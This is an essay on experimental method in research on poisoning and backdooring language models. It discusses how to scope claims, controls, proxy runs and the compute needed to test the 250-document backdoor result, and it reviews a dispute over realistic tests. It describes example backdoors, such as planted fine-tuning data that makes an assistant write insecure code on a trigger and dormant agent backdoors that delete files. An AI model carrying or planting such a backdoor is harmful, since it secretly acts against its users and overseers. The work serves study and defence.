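Even the most complete poisoning experiments leave out part of the route from a planted web page to a released model. This is fine if the conclusions cover only what was tested, but researchers often conclude more. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 34 of them, at least part of the argument extended results to other models, often larger ones, without enough evidence. Only five of the 34 discussed the problem. Those papers covered language model security in general, and a poisoning study has even more room for this mistake because its data collection, training stage and later training can also differ from the real case.

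### Writing the claim as one sentence

An experimenter can catch most mismatches by writing the claim as one sentence before designing the test. The sentence should name the training stage, the attacker's budget, what the attacker knows, the planted behaviour and the deployed system. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses 34 traits to describe published attacks, but these five are enough to start with. The claim that fine-tuning data is a security risk is too vague to test because it names only the training stage. A testable claim would be that a contractor who can't see the model's weights can add 60 examples to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 and make the released assistant write insecure code whenever a user mentions a certain library.

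The next step is to compare each part of the claim with the experiment and mark it as reproduced, replaced or omitted. A replaced part, such as a small model in place of a large one, needs evidence that the two behave alike. An omitted part has to be removed from the claim or stated as a condition. For example, Hu and colleagues write that their only assumption is that the poisoned documents enter the corpus at random positions. This condition is substantial because an attacker who runs a poisoned website controls only what the site serves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that the corpus builder controls the crawling, filtering and final selection.

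The attacker's knowledge is the easiest part of the threat model to get wrong, because an experimenter can add to it by accident. Suppose a team tries ten styles of poisoned document on the same model and reports the best one. A real attacker who poisons pre-training data can't run these trials, because the target model doesn't exist yet. The team could avoid giving the attacker this advantage by choosing the style on one model and measuring the attack on another with a different architecture and different training data.

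### Four claims and the tests they need

The table gives the smallest set-up that would test each of four common claims. Every test also needs several random seeds and near-trigger prompts.

| Claim | Least set-up | Acceptable substitutes | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons pre-training | Put the text on web pages, run extraction, filters and deduplication, train from scratch on what survives, then run all of post-training | Saved copies of pages; a smaller model with as many tokens per parameter | A model trained on the same corpus without the planted text |
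| An outsider poisons a model update | Train a finished model on new web text and replayed old data with a realistic learning-rate schedule, then repeat any post-training that the developer would repeat | A small open model; an older crawl that the model has not seen | The same update without poison, and the model before the update |
| A contractor poisons fine-tuning | Add examples that pass the project's checks to a realistic dataset, then run every later stage | A public instruction dataset; hired reviewers in place of the company's own | The same fine-tuning without poison, with as many updates |
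| A supplier ships a backdoored model | Plant the backdoor by any method, then apply the buyer's tests, further training and software | A backdoor fine-tuned into an open model | A clean model put through the same tests, to count false alarms |

An experiment can test one claim well and another poorly. *Sleeper Agents* studies backdoors fine-tuned into finished models. Such fine-tuning is a poor test of an attack through the web, but a dishonest supplier could do the same thing, so the paper is much better evidence about suppliers. The hard part for the supplier comes later, when the buyer inspects the model and perhaps trains it further. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside agent software, where the trigger might be a tool's name or a set of permissions.

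The later stages matter for the contractor because different people may supply data to each one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* argues for auditing post-training as a whole instead of evaluating one stage at a time, as is usual. Attackers at two stages can reinforce each other, and testing either stage alone would miss that.

### What the controls rule out

A matched clean model has the same architecture, training length, schedule and post-training as the poisoned one. Comparing the two shows how much of any loss in quality comes from the poison. The experimenter should also give the clean model the triggered prompts, to see how often it produces the planted behaviour anyway. This check matters a great deal for insecure code or a preference for one brand, which clean models also show, but little for a command containing the attacker's own web address, which a clean model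 would hardly produce by chance. The number of prompts limits which rates the check can rule out. If none of 1,000 prompts produces the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

A developer trains the final model only once, so the attacker cares about the chance that the attack works in a single run. Researchers need several seeds to estimate that chance. Three successes in three runs can show that the result wasn't a single lucky run, but they don't show that the attack is reliable, because an attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

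Near-trigger prompts should differ from the real ones only in the part that is supposed to activate the backdoor. To test their rare string, Hu and colleagues kept the task and the added block of text the same but replaced the string with a neutral identifier. This rules out the possibility that the model was reacting to the rest of the block. For a backdoor that depends on the year 2026, the closest comparison would be the same prompt dated 2025.

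### 250 documents and a 70-billion-parameter model

Consider the claim that 250 web documents can backdoor a deployed 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The best-known evidence for it is the from-scratch experiment by Souly and colleagues, which matches the claim in some parts only:

| Part of the claim | What the experiment did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pre-training from scratch | Reproduced |
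| Budget | 250 documents at random positions | Reproduced |
| Attacker's knowledge | Poison that uses no information about the target model | Reproduced |
| Route through the web | Direct insertion into the corpus | Omitted |
| Model and corpus | At most 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens | Replaced |
| Behaviour | Gibberish, where the claim allows any backdoor | Replaced |
| Deployed system | No post-training | Omitted |

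The evidence supports the claim that 250 poisoned documents in the training corpus can make models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 260 billion tokens, write gibberish after a trigger when tested before post-training. This is still an important result. Any broader claim needs evidence from other work, and each added piece of evidence brings its own condition.

The phrase "250 web documents" also doesn't distinguish between documents posted online and documents that enter the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 10 of 250 successfully posted comments would enter the corpus.

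A direct test of the claim would be very expensive. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Each token needs roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For the two runs, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.0 × 10²² operations.

The 70-billion-parameter run needs about 207 times as much computation as the largest run in the 250-document study, and about 17 times as much as all 72 of that study's models combined. At the price and efficiency of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, it would cost roughly $11 million. Three poisoned runs and one clean run would cost more than $40 million, not counting post-training.

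### When a cheaper run can stand in for the full one

Most researchers will have to use a proxy, a cheaper experiment in place of the one the claim describes. A good argument for a proxy is that it has correctly predicted the full experiment's results in cases where someone ran both. The usual argument, that the proxy resembles the full experiment, is weaker.

A small experiment can resemble the training run it stands in for and still mislead. Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets to decide which one to use for a large model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by ranking 23 datasets with a 125-million-parameter model and comparing the result with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models, whose settings were tuned separately for each dataset. When the small model was trained at an ordinary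 learning rate, the two rankings matched poorly. Raising that rate slightly was enough to reverse the small model's ranking of one pair of datasets. With a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings rose above 0.95, where 1 means identical order.

The proxy with the very low learning rate was the better predictor, even though nobody would train a real model that way. Poisoning researchers can use the same method of comparing a proxy with full results before relying on it, but they shouldn't copy the learning rate. Wang and colleagues ranked datasets by loss on ordinary text, and their largest models had only 1 billion parameters. Learning rate can also affect the attack itself. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo fine-tuning runs, it changed the number of poisoned examples needed by more than a factor of four.

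A proxy could also rank several attacks correctly but be far off on the number of documents each one needs. The comparison should therefore use the same quantity as the claim. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is the success rate measured after post-training when the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents.

### A cheaper series of experiments

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens gets about 143 tokens per parameter, about seven times the compute-optimal amount. A series of experiments on smaller models could keep that ratio and run the whole pipeline, including post-training, at the three sizes that Hu and colleagues used. Each full run would be paired with a proxy run that, like the runs in the 250-document study, uses 20 tokens per parameter and no post-training.

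| Model size | Tokens in the full run | Operations | Tokens in the proxy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 86 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 12 billion | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.7 billion | 243 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 34 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 4 billion | 571 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

Each model size needs one clean run and three runs, with different seeds, for each of 100, 250 and 1,000 poisoned documents. With these ten full runs and ten proxies per size, the series takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/22 of the operations in one 70-billion-parameter run. Post-training would add perhaps a tenth, based on Olmo 3.

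For the claim to cover poisoning through the web, the experimenters would plant the documents in saved web pages before filtering and deduplication, and report how many they had to plant for the required number to get through. The poison should contain two backdoors with different triggers, one that makes the model produce gibberish and one that does something an attacker might want, such as producing the download command. The second backdoor will probably fail at these doses, since even 2,500 documents produced a final attack success rate of only 1.4% in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent. If it does fail, the claim would have to say "gibberish backdoor" instead of "backdoor". One run at each size should use only the gibberish documents as poison, to check that the two backdoors don't affect each other.

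The experimenters would use the results at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to work out how the proxy's success rate relates to the finished model's. They would then run the 4-billion-parameter proxies and write down a prediction for the full runs before starting them. If the full results fall within the predicted range at all three doses, the proxy has passed one test. If the proxies succeed and the finished models don't, the proxy can't support any claim about deployed models, and the experimenters should report the small-scale result without extrapolating.

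Passing would also make existing results more useful, because the 13-billion-parameter runs of Souly and colleagues are the same kind of proxy. Together with the small series, they would support a forecast for a fully trained 13-billion-parameter model. One full run at that size, with 1.86 trillion tokens, could check the forecast using about 1/29 of the computation of the 70-billion-parameter run. It would also reduce the final extrapolation to 70 billion parameters from a factor of 17.5, starting at 4 billion, to a factor of 5.4. The whole small series covers a factor of less than 7.

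This series still leaves out the long gaps between poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the average gap is 2.3 billion tokens in the 4-billion-parameter run and 40 billion in the 70-billion-parameter run. Training the smallest model on the full 10 trillion tokens could cover this. It would take 3.6 × 10²² operations, less than two of the 13-billion-parameter runs, and would reproduce the corpus, the dose and the gaps exactly, changing only the model. Since small models seem to forget faster, a backdoor that survived would be strong evidence that dilution doesn't protect larger models. If the backdoor didn't survive, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model would have trained on more than 800 times its compute-optimal number of tokens.

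With a clean control for the extra experiment, the whole programme would take about as much computation as Souly and colleagues used to train their 72 models. It would still not prove the claim about 70 billion parameters. Halder and colleagues found that the exponent in their law for general damage changed with both model size and training time, so a trend that holds from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters could change in larger models. But the claim would then be a forecast supported by earlier correct predictions instead of an analogy.

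### How claims grow when others repeat them

Writers tend to drop a finding's conditions when they repeat it. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, an article for business readers, reports the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents are enough to open a backdoor in a large language model. It doesn't mention that the largest model had 13 billion parameters, that the backdoor made the models output gibberish, or that the models had no post-training. The article also warns that malicious inputs can stay in a system indefinitely, although the study's language-switch backdoor faded when the researchers continued training on clean text. It then discusses forecasting errors that could stop a production line, but the study did not test for such errors.

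The article also mixes up training stages. It illustrates the threat to businesses with Microsoft's finding that companies hide prompts in "summarise with AI" buttons to influence an assistant's memory. This can affect what an assistant recommends, but it happens after the model is released and does not change the training data, so it is not evidence of how many documents would poison a model.

Researchers make similar mistakes. In their related work section, Hu and colleagues write that Souly and colleagues induced behaviours that survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but Souly and colleagues had left that question to future work. A reader who relied on the later paper would think that one of the main gaps in the evidence had been filled.

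Matsuoka's paper shows how to avoid this. It considers a hidden rule that lies dormant in many copies of an AI agent until a message activates it and the agents delete files and backups. Matsuoka splits the scenario into steps and grades the evidence for each one. Level A is a controlled experiment, level B is an observation of a real system or released product, level C is a confirmed incident and level D is a hypothesis. Even if every step has worked in a laboratory, the full path is still only a scenario until one observation covers all of it. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack up to August 2026, and concludes only that its components are technically credible.

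By that rule, combining the 250-document threshold with the estimate for web comments gives only a scenario, made of two level A results.

### The dispute over realistic tests

Researchers disagree about how realistic a poisoning test has to be before it is worth publishing. The case for strict standards draws on federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model and send back only their updates. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that in leading attack papers, the attacker controls up to 25% of participants. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

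With more plausible numbers, the attacks did much less damage. When 0.1% of participants supplied poisoned data and the system had no special defence, accuracy on a handwriting dataset fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. Earlier papers had claimed that a single malicious participant could stop such a system from learning at all. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that simple defences protected the model as well as elaborate ones that used far more computation and memory. Unrealistic tests can therefore lead researchers to work on the wrong defences.

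However, their conclusion that these systems are highly robust has limits. With no defence in place, attackers who controlled only 0.01% of participants and altered the updates directly, instead of the data, lowered accuracy on the same dataset to 73.4%. The study also covers only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy. A good backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged, so a small drop in accuracy is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

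Defenders of simpler experiments can also reply that unrealistic assumptions sometimes hide a danger. Earlier pre-training studies assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the corpus, which made attacks on very large models look impractical. A later experiment, which trained models to produce gibberish, a behaviour few attackers want, showed that a fixed number of documents might be enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who found that many image attacks fail under ordinary training conditions, still consider proof-of-concept papers valuable for understanding the threat from large unchecked datasets.

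Early warnings can also lead to fixes. Carlini and colleagues never trained a model on data from the expired domains they bought, yet the maintainers of six datasets published hashes to block the attack. Souly and colleagues argue that publicity favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This argument is persuasive for developers who keep and inspect their data, but less so for people who download a finished model and never see its training data.

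The practical objection to strict standards is that testing full-size models is expensive. If only those tests counted, a few companies would produce all the evidence about the safety of their own products, and they might not publish bad results. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that another decade of work in the field may bring no meaningful progress. Yet even they accept that rigorous backdoor experiments on leading models are computationally infeasible, since each needs training from scratch and a clean baseline. Two of them, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also worked on the 250-document study.

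They propose that researchers state whether a paper studies a real-world vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it by that aim instead of expecting full realism. A demonstration against a real system can be useful even if the harm is hard to measure precisely, while a scientific study should address a narrow problem that can be defined and measured well. By this standard, the gibberish experiment is good science, and its simple behaviour is an advantage because anyone can measure it.

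Supporters of realism can still make the strong counterargument that readers rarely distinguish the two aims. Even if a paper states its aim, the first press summary may leave it out. A company with a limited security budget has to decide whether to spend it on filtering web text, checking contractors or restricting what its agents can do. If every attack succeeds in the laboratory, those results can't help it choose.

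The two sides are mostly defending different claims. One small experiment can show that an attack is possible, and requiring a full-size model would delay useful warnings. An estimate of how many documents an attacker needs, or of how likely a released model is to carry a backdoor, depends on the parts of training that small experiments replace or omit. Researchers who can't afford to include those parts can still make the narrower claim that an attack is possible. Only outsiders would have to pay the $11 million. A developer could follow the suggestion of Zhang, Rando and colleagues and plant harmless backdoors in a run it already planned, paying almost nothing extra, although it would need to get the clean baseline from smaller models or an earlier checkpoint.
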